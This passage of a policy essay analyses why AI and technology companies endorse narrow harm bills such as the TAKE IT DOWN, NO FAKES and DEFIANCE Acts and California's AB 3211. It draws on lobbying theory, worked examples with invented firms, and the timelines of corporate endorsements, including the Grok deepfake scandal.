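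Colorado's largest electricity provider, Xcel Energy, behaved much as the model predicts. It opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004, then discovered that the standard burdened its biggest competitors much more heavily because they ran older natural gas plants. In 2007 it joined the successful campaign for a stricter one. Alcoa also had an advantage, because long-term contracts supplied nearly 70% of its smelting operations with hydroelectric power. Its competitor Noranda Aluminum, whose only smelter depended on a mostly coal-fired utility, lobbied against the 2009 bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

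Kennard also tested the theory statistically, counting a firm as a supporter of the 2009 bill if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Firms were more likely to support it if more of their competitors were in areas that relied on coal power or had coal reserves. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with a rise of around 70% in the probability of support, relative to the base rate. The effect of coal use in a firm's own area was small and not statistically significant. These are correlations, and location is only a rough proxy for a firm's costs, but the results suggest companies consider how a law affects their competitors as well as themselves.

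The theory fits some narrow harm bills better than others. Duo, the invented platform owner from the previous section, had much lower costs under the TAKE IT DOWN Act than a rival without a removal system. Much of that difference is the cost of building and running the system, which a platform must pay however many users it has. Such costs may not change prices much, but they can keep small platforms out of the market. Duo could therefore benefit from endorsing the Act even if its reputation didn't improve and it faced no frontier law.

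### Giving something up to avoid a stricter law

Companies sometimes restrain themselves before any law requires it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain this by comparing consumers who might campaign for regulation to a business that might enter a new market. Consumers will campaign only if a law would benefit them by more than the campaign costs. Companies can deter them by making voluntary improvements that leave less to gain from a law.

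To take an invented example, suppose a strict pollution law would be worth $100 million to consumers, who would have to spend $40 million to get it passed. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth $70 million, the law would add only $30 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. Consumers end up with $70 million instead of the $60 million they would have had after paying for the campaign. The companies also gain if the voluntary improvements cost them less than the law would have. Maxwell and colleagues work out when self-regulation benefits both sides like this, so a strategic motive doesn't by itself make the result bad for the public.

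They also found that companies released less toxic chemical waste when the threat of regulation was greater, as measured by membership in conservation groups. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds activists who can boycott a company. In its model, a company facing a public regulator restrains itself to preempt regulation, and activists boycott the company to make regulation more likely. A company has little reason to restrain itself preemptively unless a legislature seems likely to act.

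A company may also benefit from a law's weaknesses. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, firms sometimes lobby for inefficient rules and then profit as "good citizens" by letting socially responsible employees correct the resulting problems. Such a company might support a weak deepfake law and then advertise that its own safeguards go further. A company that wanted the strongest law possible would make the same public endorsement but would probably propose different amendments.

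Endorsing a narrow harm bill differs from voluntary restraint. In the pollution example, companies make a strict law less valuable by partly solving the problem it would address. Removing sexual deepfakes within 48 hours does not reduce the risk that an AI model will help someone build a biological weapon, so the public has as much to gain from a frontier bill as before. A strategic concession therefore works only if something else connects the two bills. Legislators may have little time for AI, or may want to pass just one prominent AI law before an election. They may also agree to a trade, such as child-safety rules in return for preemption.

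### Real preferences and adjustment to the inevitable

Political scientists have debated whether business support for a law shows what companies really want. They include Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, David Broockman, and Jacob Grumbach in work on cap and trade. A company may support a law because it prefers the law to having none. It may also prefer no law but consider one inevitable, and support a version it can live with to have a say in the details. Either reason could have led the companies in the US Climate Action Partnership to publish draft legislation.

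Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, argues that a company's strategy depends on both whether a policy would help or hurt it and how much regulatory pressure it perceives. The combinations produce four strategies, including opposition, support and hedging. A company can therefore change its strategy without changing what it wants. For example, a developer that would lose money under an audit requirement might oppose the requirement while it expects to win, then propose a milder version once it expects to lose.

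Opposition to a bill can also be a poor guide to what a company wants. *Breaking Ranks*, a study of business coalitions in climate policy, argues that companies take positions partly in response to pressure from other members of their coalitions, which can lead to "strategic opposition". Businesses are most likely to unite against a law that would hurt most of them, seems avoidable, and is unpopular with the people they answer to, including their peers. They are more likely to divide when some of them stand to benefit. An AI developer might therefore let its trade association attack a frontier bill it could accept, because it would lose allies on other issues if it broke with the association.

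A company that endorses a bill late, when it is already likely to pass, may have given up fighting it, but it may also have a real interest in the law. In Kennard's model, as the policymaker's own interest in regulation falls towards zero, the firm that would benefit from regulation stops contributing, while the firm that would lose keeps paying to prevent it. If lobbying also has a fixed cost, the supportive firm may stay out of politics entirely until the policymaker becomes more favourable. Kennard gives the example of George W. Bush's presidency, when opponents of the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, did most of the lobbying on climate policy.

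A company's behavior after the political pressure disappears is better evidence of why it endorsed a bill. A company that endorsed the bill only because it seemed inevitable has reason to oppose similar bills once it thinks it can defeat them. One that benefits from the law may stop spending money on bills that have no chance of passing, but it has no reason to oppose them. This test can fail if the company's costs or beliefs change in the meantime.

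Costs often change slowly, so they explain long-standing differences between companies better than sudden reversals. Ownership may also matter. In *Fighting the Future*, Finnegan and Meckling (2026) found that the US firms most exposed to short-term investors opposed climate policy more, and argued that such investors make it hard for firms to accept costs now for benefits later. Frontier bills create a similar problem, because developers must pay for audits and safety staff now to reduce the chance of a disaster that may never happen. Two developers with identical compliance costs could disagree about a frontier bill because one has more patient owners.

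### A decision rule for endorsements

A simple rule can bring these ideas together. A company endorses a narrow harm bill if the benefits it expects from doing so exceed the costs:

R + bL + aH > aC

- R is the reputational gain from the endorsement, whether or not the bill passes.
- L is what a frontier law would cost the company, and b is how much the endorsement reduces the probability of that law.
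- H is the value the company places on the harm that the narrow law would prevent.
- C is the cost of the narrow law to the company, minus anything it gains because the law burdens its rivals.
- a is how much the endorsement increases the probability that the narrow law passes.

The rule multiplies H and C by *a* because an endorsement rarely decides whether a bill becomes law. If a bill is certain to pass, *a* is zero and supporting the bill adds no cost, because the company will have to comply whatever it says. Even a small amount of good publicity then makes an endorsement worthwhile.

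Suppose Duo is considering whether to endorse the NO FAKES Act, which would cost the company $3 million a year if passed. Duo's support would make the bill 10 percentage points more likely to pass, so endorsing it adds an expected cost of $300,000 a year. Frontier laws like those of California, New York and Illinois would cost Duo $11.5 million a year. The table shows three versions of Duo, each with only one motive.

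| Duo's motive | Reputational gain | Expected saving on frontier laws | Value of harm prevented | Added expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic concession | $0 | 4% of $11.5 million = $460,000 | $0 | $300,000 | Endorse |
| Sincere agreement | $0 | $0 | 10% of $5 million = $500,000 | $300,000 | Endorse |
| Reputational positioning | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 | Endorse |

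All three would write the same letter and probably give the same reason for it, since a company acting strategically would hardly tell legislators so. In all three cases, copying singers' and actors' voices does harm them, so the letter could be entirely accurate and legislators could still learn nothing from it about why Duo sent it.

Real companies are more likely to have mixed motives. Suppose Duo expects $120,000 from better publicity, $115,000 from a one-point drop in the chance of frontier laws, and $100,000 from preventing harm, for a total of $335,000. If any one of these were missing, it would stay silent. If the three motives instead had the strengths shown in the table, Duo would endorse the bill whichever one was removed. Asking whether a company would have endorsed a bill without a particular motive is therefore useful but can mislead. In the second case, the answer is yes for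 every motive, even though Duo would have stayed silent if it had none of them.

Solo, the developer without a platform, would pay only $200,000 a year under NO FAKES. If its endorsement also raised the bill's chances by 10 percentage points, its expected cost would rise by $20,000. Publicity worth $21,000 would justify endorsing. So would a drop of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of frontier laws, or a belief that preventing the harm is worth $250,000 a year. Almost any company in Solo's position would therefore endorse the bill.

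This is why endorsing a bill that costs a company almost nothing reveals so little about whether the company cares about the harm. Suppose half of all AI companies care strongly about preventing a certain harm. If a bill is expensive for them, perhaps 80% of the companies that care will endorse it, along with 20% of the others. An endorsement should then raise an observer's estimate that the company cares from 50% to 80%. If the bill costs almost nothing, perhaps 95% of the companies that care and 90% of the others will endorse it, and the estimate rises only to 51%. Refusing to endorse this second bill would reveal more, since only a third of the companies that refused would be ones that care.

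Costs can also explain why a company's position seems inconsistent. A company might value preventing catastrophic harm at $5 million a year and preventing deepfakes at $1 million, yet support only the deepfake bill because the frontier bill would cost it far more. Its support for the deepfake bill, even if sincere, wouldn't show that it considered deepfakes the greater danger.

### Whether small concessions reduce demand for stricter laws

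The strategic explanation depends heavily on *b*, the amount by which an endorsement reduces the chance of a frontier law. With no other motive, Duo needs a reduction of about 2.6 percentage points to cover its $300,000 cost, while Solo needs less than 0.2 points. A company therefore only has to believe that endorsing a deepfake bill will make a frontier law slightly less likely.

Some experimental evidence suggests that concessions can reduce demand for regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to limit the damage they do. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

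It helps that the experiments included officials and activists, who have more influence over legislation than most voters and might have been expected to see through a modest promise. Still, the experiments measured how people responded to information about voluntary programmes. They did not follow real bills through a legislature, where lobbyists on both sides would also try to influence the result.

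The effect is likely to be smaller when companies endorse a statute on a different problem. Malhotra and colleagues studied voluntary action and regulation that both concerned the environment, so people could reasonably think that one made the other less necessary. A law on sexual deepfakes gives people no similar reason to stop worrying about cyberattacks. The effects were also strongest when a whole industry acted together, which rarely happens on AI bills. And endorsing a bill is a weaker commitment than joining a voluntary programme, because the company only asks legislators to act and does not promise to change its own behaviour.

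The experiments are more relevant when a company offers a weak version of the same kind of law. A developer that publishes its own safety framework, or supports a bill requiring only disclosure, might persuade legislators that mandatory audits are unnecessary. Preemption works differently because a federal statute can displace state frontier laws even if public support for them has not fallen. In that case, *b* depends on what the bill says and whether the endorsement helps it pass.

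Concessions could also make stricter laws more likely. Kovvali (2023), in *Stark Choices for Corporate Reform*, argues that reformers need not choose between changing companies from within and regulating them from outside. Internal reforms can make regulation easier, because companies that have already changed may stop resisting new rules or even support them. Public support for requiring a practice by law also sometimes increases after a company announces it, although people's politics affect their response. If endorsing a chatbot bill made legislators more confident about regulating AI, *b* would be negative, and a company worried about frontier laws would have a strategic reason not to endorse the bill.

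### What each explanation predicts

A letter of support is consistent with any motive, so better evidence has to come from the company's other behaviour. Timing is useful evidence if a company starts supporting narrow harm bills when a frontier bill is close to passing and loses interest once the frontier bill fails. It is less useful during a scandal, when a company that cares about victims and one that cares about its image both have reasons to speak. Requests for amendments are harder to fake because amendments change what the company must do. If a company asks for a duty that would raise its own costs but not its rivals', the simplest explanation is that it wants the bill to work.

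A company's spending can reveal priorities that its public statements hide. Companies influence politics by supplying information, giving money and mobilising the public, and an endorsement letter is among the cheapest ways to do so. A company that writes one letter for a child-safety bill and spends millions fighting a frontier bill cares more about the outcome of the frontier bill, but it doesn't necessarily see the two as connected. It may expect the child-safety bill to pass without its help.

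Comparing companies helps separate motives from costs. If most of the companies endorsing a bill would pay little under it, cost is the most likely explanation. If companies with similar costs take different positions, their beliefs, owners or public images may matter more. The table lists advantage over rivals separately because it can lead a company to support a bill without any of the three main motives. The table's predictions are tendencies, and a company with mixed motives may fit several rows.

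| Explanation | Timing | Amendments | Spending | Differences between firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic concession | Support appears when a frontier law or preemption is under negotiation, and fades when the threat does | Seeks preemption, or a narrow bill in place of a frontier bill | Spends far more on stopping frontier laws than on passing the narrow bill | Strongest among firms with the most to lose from frontier laws |
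| Sincere agreement | Support follows evidence of harm and continues after frontier bills fail | Seeks changes that make the law work better, even at the firm's own expense | Pays for lobbying and safeguards even when they bring little publicity | Follows beliefs and earlier practice more closely than cost |
| Reputational positioning | Support follows scandals, lawsuits or hearings, or comes once the bill is popular | Shows little interest in the details, or quietly seeks weaker duties | Spends more on publicity than on getting the bill passed | Strongest among well-known consumer brands and firms under criticism |
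| Advantage over rivals | Support appears once the law has a realistic chance, and lasts as long as the cost advantage | Opposes carve-outs and other help for competitors | Lobbies hardest for the provisions that burden rivals most | Firms with low compliance costs support the bill while their high-cost rivals oppose it |

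## How deepfake scandals led to company endorsements in Congress

If companies endorse bills to help their reputations, their support should come after a scandal or once a bill is popular. The histories of the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the NO FAKES Act include examples of both. But some companies backed these bills when the bills still seemed unlikely to pass. OpenAI, for example, supported NO FAKES nearly two years before any committee approved it.

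### The school cases and the Taylor Swift images

Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate used an AI editing app to turn one of her social media photos into a fake nude, which he circulated on Snapchat. Fake nudes of eight more girls spread among her classmates the next day, according to Blaze Media's *‘Take It Down Act’ targets deepfake perverts exploiting teens online* (2025). The authorities charged the student with a misdemeanour, but the images stayed online, and Berry's mother appealed to Snapchat's owner, Snap. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the family's home state, has said Snap took the images down only after he intervened. Similar images of Francesca Mani, a high school student in New Jersey, appeared the same autumn.

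In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the message board 4chan and on X. One post drew more than 47 million views before X removed it. Microsoft changed the model behind Designer, its image generator, to prevent further abuse. That month, senators questioned the chief executives of Meta, TikTok, Snap, X and Discord at a hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online.

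Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. Well before it came to a vote, its supporters blamed the platforms that hosted the images as well as the people who made them. Maurine Molak, who co-founded an anti-bullying charity, said that social media platforms have had the ability and time to fix the problem but "have fallen short" (Office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito, 2024). RAINN, the largest US organisation against sexual violence, and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that Swift was one victim among many, including teenage girls in the senators' own communities. They added that no federal law required platforms to remove such images on request.

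### Who endorsed TAKE IT DOWN, and when

Microsoft endorsed the bill in the summer of 2024, shortly before the Senate Commerce Committee considered it. Meta, TikTok, IBM and the dating companies Bumble and Match Group were also supporters by the end of the week in which the committee unanimously approved it, according to the committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act*. TechNet, the trade association, praised the sponsors for their work on the problem. Internet Works, a coalition of internet companies, supported passage and said an amendment had made compliance easier for small and medium-sized companies.

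The Senate passed the bill unanimously later that year, but the House didn't vote on it before the Congress ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it. The Senate passed the new version on 13 February 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Bill to Protect Teenagers from Online Image Abuse* reported that Google also supported it by then. President Trump announced his support in March, and Melania Trump campaigned for the bill.

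Most of the remaining large companies joined in April. Snap announced its support in *Enhancing the Safety of our Community* (2025) on 8 April, the day the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill. The next day, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC, 2025) sent House leaders a letter whose signatories included X, Roblox, Adobe and TikTok, as well as Berry and Mani. Amazon, Google, Meta and X signed a separate industry letter, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. That week, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise promised a vote.

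Several business groups waited even longer to endorse the bill jointly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter on S. 146* (2025), which the software association BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council also signed, mentions that the bill was already on the House calendar for the week of 28 April. The Chamber had first supported the bill in 2024, but the joint endorsement came shortly before the House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2.

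| Company | First recorded support | Stage of the bill | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Summer 2024 | Just before the Senate committee's vote | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Meta, TikTok, IBM, Bumble, Match Group | Summer 2024 | Around the Senate committee's vote | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Google | By February 2025 | Second passage by the Senate | Broadband Breakfast |
| Snap | 8 April 2025 | Day of the House committee's approval | Snap |
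| X, Roblox, Adobe | 9 April 2025 | Just after the House committee's approval | NCMEC |
| Amazon | April 2025 | Just after the House committee's approval | Senate Commerce Committee |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in any of these letters or on the Senate's lists of supporters, and neither company seems to have endorsed the bill elsewhere. In reply to senators' questions, OpenAI did say that it checked uploaded images against NCMEC's database of digital fingerprints, with exemptions for some customers, and trained its models to refuse requests for erotic content. The Act would have required little of either company because its removal duty applies to platforms that host users' posts, so the burden of complying probably doesn't explain their silence. They may have had no reason to speak, since few people blamed them for what appeared on social media.

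The Senate's lists of the bill's supporters are incomplete. An undated Senate Commerce Committee list of 86 supporters includes Google but not Adobe or Roblox, while a longer committee list adds both. Neither list includes Amazon, Snap or X, although all three endorsed the bill in writing.

The two April letters also differed on who was at fault. The industry letter said that "bad actors" were misusing AI and that the bill would hold them accountable, while the NCMEC letter said that victims suffered because social media companies "refuse to remove" sexual images. Companies don't choose every word of a coalition letter, but X signed both, including the one that sharply criticized its own industry, which suggests that it thought not signing would look worse.

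### Copied voices and the NO FAKES Act

In April 2023, an anonymous producer released a song with AI imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It became a standard example in arguments for a federal right over a person's voice and likeness. *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026), a summary of the NO FAKES Act by the consultancy Cogent Strategies, still opens with it. A group of senators published a draft of the bill in October 2023 and heard from six witnesses about it in April 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Act Reintroduced to Support from Both Big Tech and Creators*.

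OpenAI had its own scandal in May 2024, when it demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky, which many listeners thought sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. Johansson said she had turned down a request from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to voice the product, and she called for legislation to protect people's rights. OpenAI replied that another actress had recorded Sky and that it had never meant to imitate Johansson, but it stopped using the voice.

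When the senators formally introduced NO FAKES about two months later, its supporters included OpenAI, Disney, the major record companies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The timing is consistent with OpenAI trying to protect its reputation, since a company accused of copying an actress's voice had an obvious reason to support a bill that actors wanted. But the dates alone don't show that the dispute changed OpenAI's position. The company could have endorsed the draft earlier, but the bill itself had only just been introduced.

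More technology companies were listed as supporters when the sponsors reintroduced NO FAKES in April 2025. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, named OpenAI, Google, Amazon and IBM, and mistakenly included Adobe. IPWatchdog removed Adobe from its article two days later and explained the error. Lists compiled by people who want a bill to pass are therefore weaker evidence than a company's own statement, such as YouTube's endorsement.

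YouTube said it had worked with the RIAA, the Motion Picture Association and the bill's sponsors to reach agreement on the bill. The two trade groups represent businesses whose music and films appear on YouTube, so its endorsement could improve relations with these partners even if most viewers never heard about it.

The sponsors introduced a revised bill in May 2026. RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026) listed OpenAI, Google and YouTube, IBM, Getty and Spotify among its supporters and noted that the White House had recommended such a law in its AI framework. When the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June, Cruz and fellow Republicans Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech, according to Cogent Strategies. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, commented on the bill's obligations for platforms.

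As of December 2026, the full Senate does not appear to have voted on NO FAKES. If neither chamber acts before the Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Every company that endorsed the bill has so far received whatever credit that brings without having to comply with it.

### What a company gains and gives up

Endorsing a bill lets a company under criticism shift attention from its failures to the help it is giving Congress. The sponsors also benefit, because industry support makes a bill look workable. In a statement the sponsors published in 2024, Meta's head of safety praised the company's "industry-leading efforts" against intimate image abuse. Snap's announcement mostly described its existing safety programmes.

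Supporters of a bill may also get a say in its text. Internet Works thanked the Senate committee for the chance to be a "constructive partner" and welcomed an amendment that helped smaller companies. A coalition that rejected the whole bill might have had more trouble getting a meeting about the details. This access can serve any of the motives, because a company that wants a workable law needs to reach the drafters just as much as one that wants a weaker law.

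Political pressure also made companies less inclined to stay silent. Annie Chestnut Tutor, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, considers industry support perhaps the hardest part of passing TAKE IT DOWN. In *The Blueprint to Passing AI and Social Media Regulations*, Tutor (2025) argues that congressional scrutiny probably helped win that support. Congress had held 24 hearings on children's online safety since 2019, often with technology executives as witnesses. This would explain why so many platforms endorsed the same bill, but it explains less well why Amazon and X waited until April 2025 while Meta and TikTok endorsed it in 2024, since all four had been under scrutiny for years.

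A company that endorses a bill gives up the chance to call the bill's rules unworkable later. It also invites people to judge its products by what it said in its endorsement letter. And it may annoy its allies on free speech, who often help technology companies resist rules on what they host. These problems mostly arise after the endorsement, when the scandal may be over.

The expected cost of an endorsement also depends on the bill's stage. Duo, the invented platform and AI company, would pay $2 million a year to comply with TAKE IT DOWN. If its endorsement in mid-2024 had made the bill five percentage points more likely to pass, that would have added $100,000 a year to its expected costs. By mid-April 2025, with the House vote already promised, an endorsement might have changed the odds by only 0.1 points and added $2,000 a year. Publicity worth $3,000 a year would have justified endorsing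 the bill in 2025 but not in 2024.

In 2024 the TAKE IT DOWN Act had bipartisan sponsors and no organised opposition in the Senate committee, but its prospects were uncertain. Only 3% of the bills introduced in that Congress became law, according to Tutor, and this one did not. Microsoft, Meta and TikTok therefore took more risk by endorsing it then than the companies that endorsed it after the Senate had passed it twice. The difference in risk may be smaller than it looks, because a large company could reasonably expect Congress to pass some law on intimate images eventually.

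Even the early supporters had less to change because of what they were already doing. Meta had helped develop StopNCII.org and NCMEC's Take It Down, two services that help platforms block known images. Snap used both services too, banned non-consensual imagery and had staff reviewing reports around the clock. The Act still added a legal deadline and federal penalties to what Snap described as voluntary work. Berry's case suggests that Snap didn't always act quickly on the reports it received.

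IBM had even less to lose. It runs no large social network, so the bill's duties on platforms, the expensive part for Meta or TikTok, hardly affected it. IBM praised the bill for making people liable for distributing intimate images or threatening to do so. X is the hardest case to judge. In 2024, fake nudes of Swift reached millions of people there before anyone removed them, so the 48-hour rule might have required real changes. But by the time X endorsed the bill, opposing it would almost certainly not have prevented those changes.

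NO FAKES was less certain to become law. It had not passed either chamber when OpenAI endorsed it in 2024 or when YouTube did in 2025, so neither company was just accepting a law about to pass. But YouTube already let people ask it to remove AI imitations of their face or voice, and was testing tools to find such imitations automatically. The bill's test for toolmakers protects general-purpose products, so OpenAI would have been largely safe. An early endorsement is better evidence than a late one that a company wanted the bill, but it is only modest evidence when the company expects to change so little.

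### Objections to the takedown rules

The strongest opposition to TAKE IT DOWN came from civil-liberties groups, which objected less to the criminal ban than to the duty to remove images. Digital rights groups warned that this duty could conflict with the First Amendment and lead platforms to censor lawful speech, including legal pornography (Williams, 2025, *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns As TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes*). A critic quoted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* pointed out that the removal rules lack the criminal provisions' exceptions for consensual commercial pornography and matters of public concern.

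If a politician sends a platform a valid-looking request to remove a newsworthy photograph, the platform will probably comply, because it faces a penalty for wrongly refusing and none for wrongly complying.

Some advocates for victims shared this objection. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which was founded to fight intimate image abuse, has long sought laws against it but said it could not support this one.

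Supporters replied that delay also causes harm. Slade Bond (2025), a former Justice Department official, wrote in a memorandum to House members that the bill was a constitutional and targeted response. Signatories of the NCMEC letter called the bill narrowly tailored and stressed that federal law gave victims no way to make a platform remove an image. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that making platforms responsible would let victims regain control of their images. A criminal trial may punish the person who posted an image, but it comes too late to stop the image from spreading.

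The need for speed justifies removing an image before anyone has fully investigated the complaint, but the person who posted it should still have a way to get it restored. Congress could have added an appeal without slowing the initial removal, much as the sponsors of NO FAKES did in 2026.

The lack of an appeal process may also help explain the companies' support. In the part of their April 2025 letter that the Senate committee published, Meta, Amazon, X and Google asked the House to act quickly and requested no changes. Handling appeals would have taken staff time, while wrongful removals would mostly hurt the people whose posts disappeared. The broad removal rule was therefore easier for the platforms to accept than for their users. The companies may also have avoided asking for amendments because any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate.

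NO FAKES drew similar criticism even though it included an appeal procedure. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade association whose members have included Google, opposed it, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. Amy Bos of NetChoice said the bill gave platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content. Google and its subsidiary YouTube could therefore support the bill publicly while an association linked to Google argued against it, though this doesn't prove Google wanted the bill to fail.

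### When an endorser's own chatbot made the images

In the first days of 2026, X faced a scandal over the kind of image it had asked Congress to act against. Users sent photographs of women and girls to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, and asked it to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok's account on X posted the altered pictures publicly in reply. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

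xAI bought X in March 2025, the month before X signed the letters supporting TAKE IT DOWN. The same corporate group endorsed a law against sexual deepfakes and later supplied a popular tool for making them.

TAKE IT DOWN gave victims limited help, since its platform duties were not yet in force and it doesn't apply to a company merely for making the model. It also covers only nudity and sexual acts, so it probably didn't cover many of the bikini pictures. X may have sincerely supported the law as a way to remove certain images while its parent company sold a product that caused a closely related harm. But a company that cared strongly about the victims would probably have tested its image tool for such an obvious misuse.

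xAI and X restricted Grok in stages. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation through Grok on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but did not stop the practice. On 14 January, it said it had blocked all users of the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing (Bloomberg Government, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). X also said Grok would stop generating images of real people in a state of undress where such images were illegal (SiliconANGLE, *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people*, 2026). The feature remained available in other applications, according to *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* (Tsimitakis, 2026).

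Officials pressured both companies throughout this period. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Intelligibberish's blog post *Grok's Deepfake Reckoning* (2026) adds that three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the Grok and X apps from their stores, and that by 23 January, 35 state attorneys general had called on xAI to stop the images. X's endorsement of TAKE IT DOWN nine months earlier evidently did little to protect it from blame.

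The British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January. In October, Ofcom said it had finished gathering evidence and would decide whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content. SpaceXAI, as xAI was by then called, had meanwhile stopped British users of its separate Grok service from generating, viewing or sharing pornography, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Earlier tests by Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented. The company seems more likely to have been responding to regulators than carrying out a commitment it made in 2025.

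The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent in January 2026. The bill would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue people who knowingly produce or distribute them, among others. The Senate had also passed it in 2024, but it then stalled in the House. The House still had not voted on it in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, and Speaker Mike Johnson's office did not explain why.

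OpenAI endorsed DEFIANCE in June. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*, the bill's sponsors called OpenAI the first AI company to endorse it, although their list of supporters also included Microsoft, which sells AI products. Neither X nor xAI was on the list. Their absence fits poorly with the simplest version of the reputational explanation, in which the company under most criticism endorses the bill. xAI may have judged that an endorsement would look hypocritical or give plaintiffs something to quote.

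OpenAI was in a better position to benefit, because it could distinguish itself from a rival in trouble and had its own reasons to want approval on safety. Engadget's *OpenAI endorses the Kids Online Safety Act* noted that when OpenAI endorsed that bill, which would require platforms to do more to protect children, it was facing numerous lawsuits over alleged safety failures in ChatGPT. DEFIANCE would also place little burden on OpenAI, since the bill's sponsors described it as a right to sue the individuals responsible for the images. But with the bill stuck in the House, OpenAI's support had some chance of affecting the outcome, while X's support for TAKE IT DOWN in April 2025 had hardly any.

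## OpenAI's support for a labelling bill during the SB 1047 fight

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported AB 3211 at almost the same time. The content of the bills might explain the difference, which is hard to attribute to a change in OpenAI's leadership, finances or political surroundings over so short a period. By late August 2024, legislators had removed most of what a developer like OpenAI would have found expensive in AB 3211.

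### The bill the Assembly passed

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks introduced AB 3211 in February 2024. Its sponsor was the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a project of the campaign group California Common Cause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) describes a plan to label everything AI makes, label real photographs and recordings, and make large platforms display both kinds of label. The bill therefore covered camera makers and platforms as well as AI developers.

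The spring version would have required developers to put invisible watermarks, as hard to remove as possible, into everything their systems produced, including text. Developers would have had 24 hours to report to the state any vulnerability or failure they discovered in a system. Many chatbots would have needed each user's consent before a conversation began, and independent auditors would have checked a yearly report on the harms of synthetic content. The maximum penalty was $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue, whichever was greater. The Assembly passed this version on 22 May by 62 votes to 0, with 18 members not voting, according to CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024).

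The software industry had already objected to the bill. BSA (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee on 9 April. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*, BSA called the bill "unworkable", partly because of the short deadlines for reporting watermark failures, but did not reject watermarks altogether. ITPro lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe among BSA's members. TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2024), which other business groups joined, supported the aim of building trust in online content but called some requirements impossible to meet.

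TechNet and its allies also argued that nobody had a program that could watermark text, and that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every available watermarking method. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) quotes these objections but notes that Google had announced a text watermark the month before.

### What the summer amendments removed

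The Judiciary Committee agreed that the penalties were excessive. In June, Wicks accepted a limit of $50,000 per violation, or $500,000 for intentional or grossly negligent violations, and delayed the bill's requirements until July 2026.

The Senate made larger changes on 22 August. It removed text from the bill's definitions and dropped the consent rule for chatbots, the audited risk report and the deadline for reporting failures, which legislators had already extended to 96 hours. The next day it cut the maximum penalties to $25,000 and $100,000. The most a developer with $4 billion in annual revenue could pay for one unintentional violation had fallen from $200 million to $25,000.

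The final text, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), still required all three groups to handle provenance data, which is information showing where a file came from and whether AI made it:

- AI developers whose systems could make realistic images, video or audio had to attach provenance data that was difficult to remove. They also had to offer the public a detection tool, test how well the data survived tampering, and send the test reports to the state's Department of Technology.
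- Makers of new cameras and other recording devices had to let users attach provenance data to real recordings. They also had to update older devices where this was feasible and secure.
- Platforms with at least two million monthly users in California had to label synthetic content that carried provenance data, mark content without such data as having "unknown provenance", and publish a yearly report on deceptive synthetic content.

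Several of the deleted duties would have affected ChatGPT, a chatbot that mostly produces text. The Senate had also removed the independent audit requirement, the duty that most resembled those in SB 1047. The remaining developer duties were much closer to what OpenAI had already promised.

### Supporters and opponents in late August

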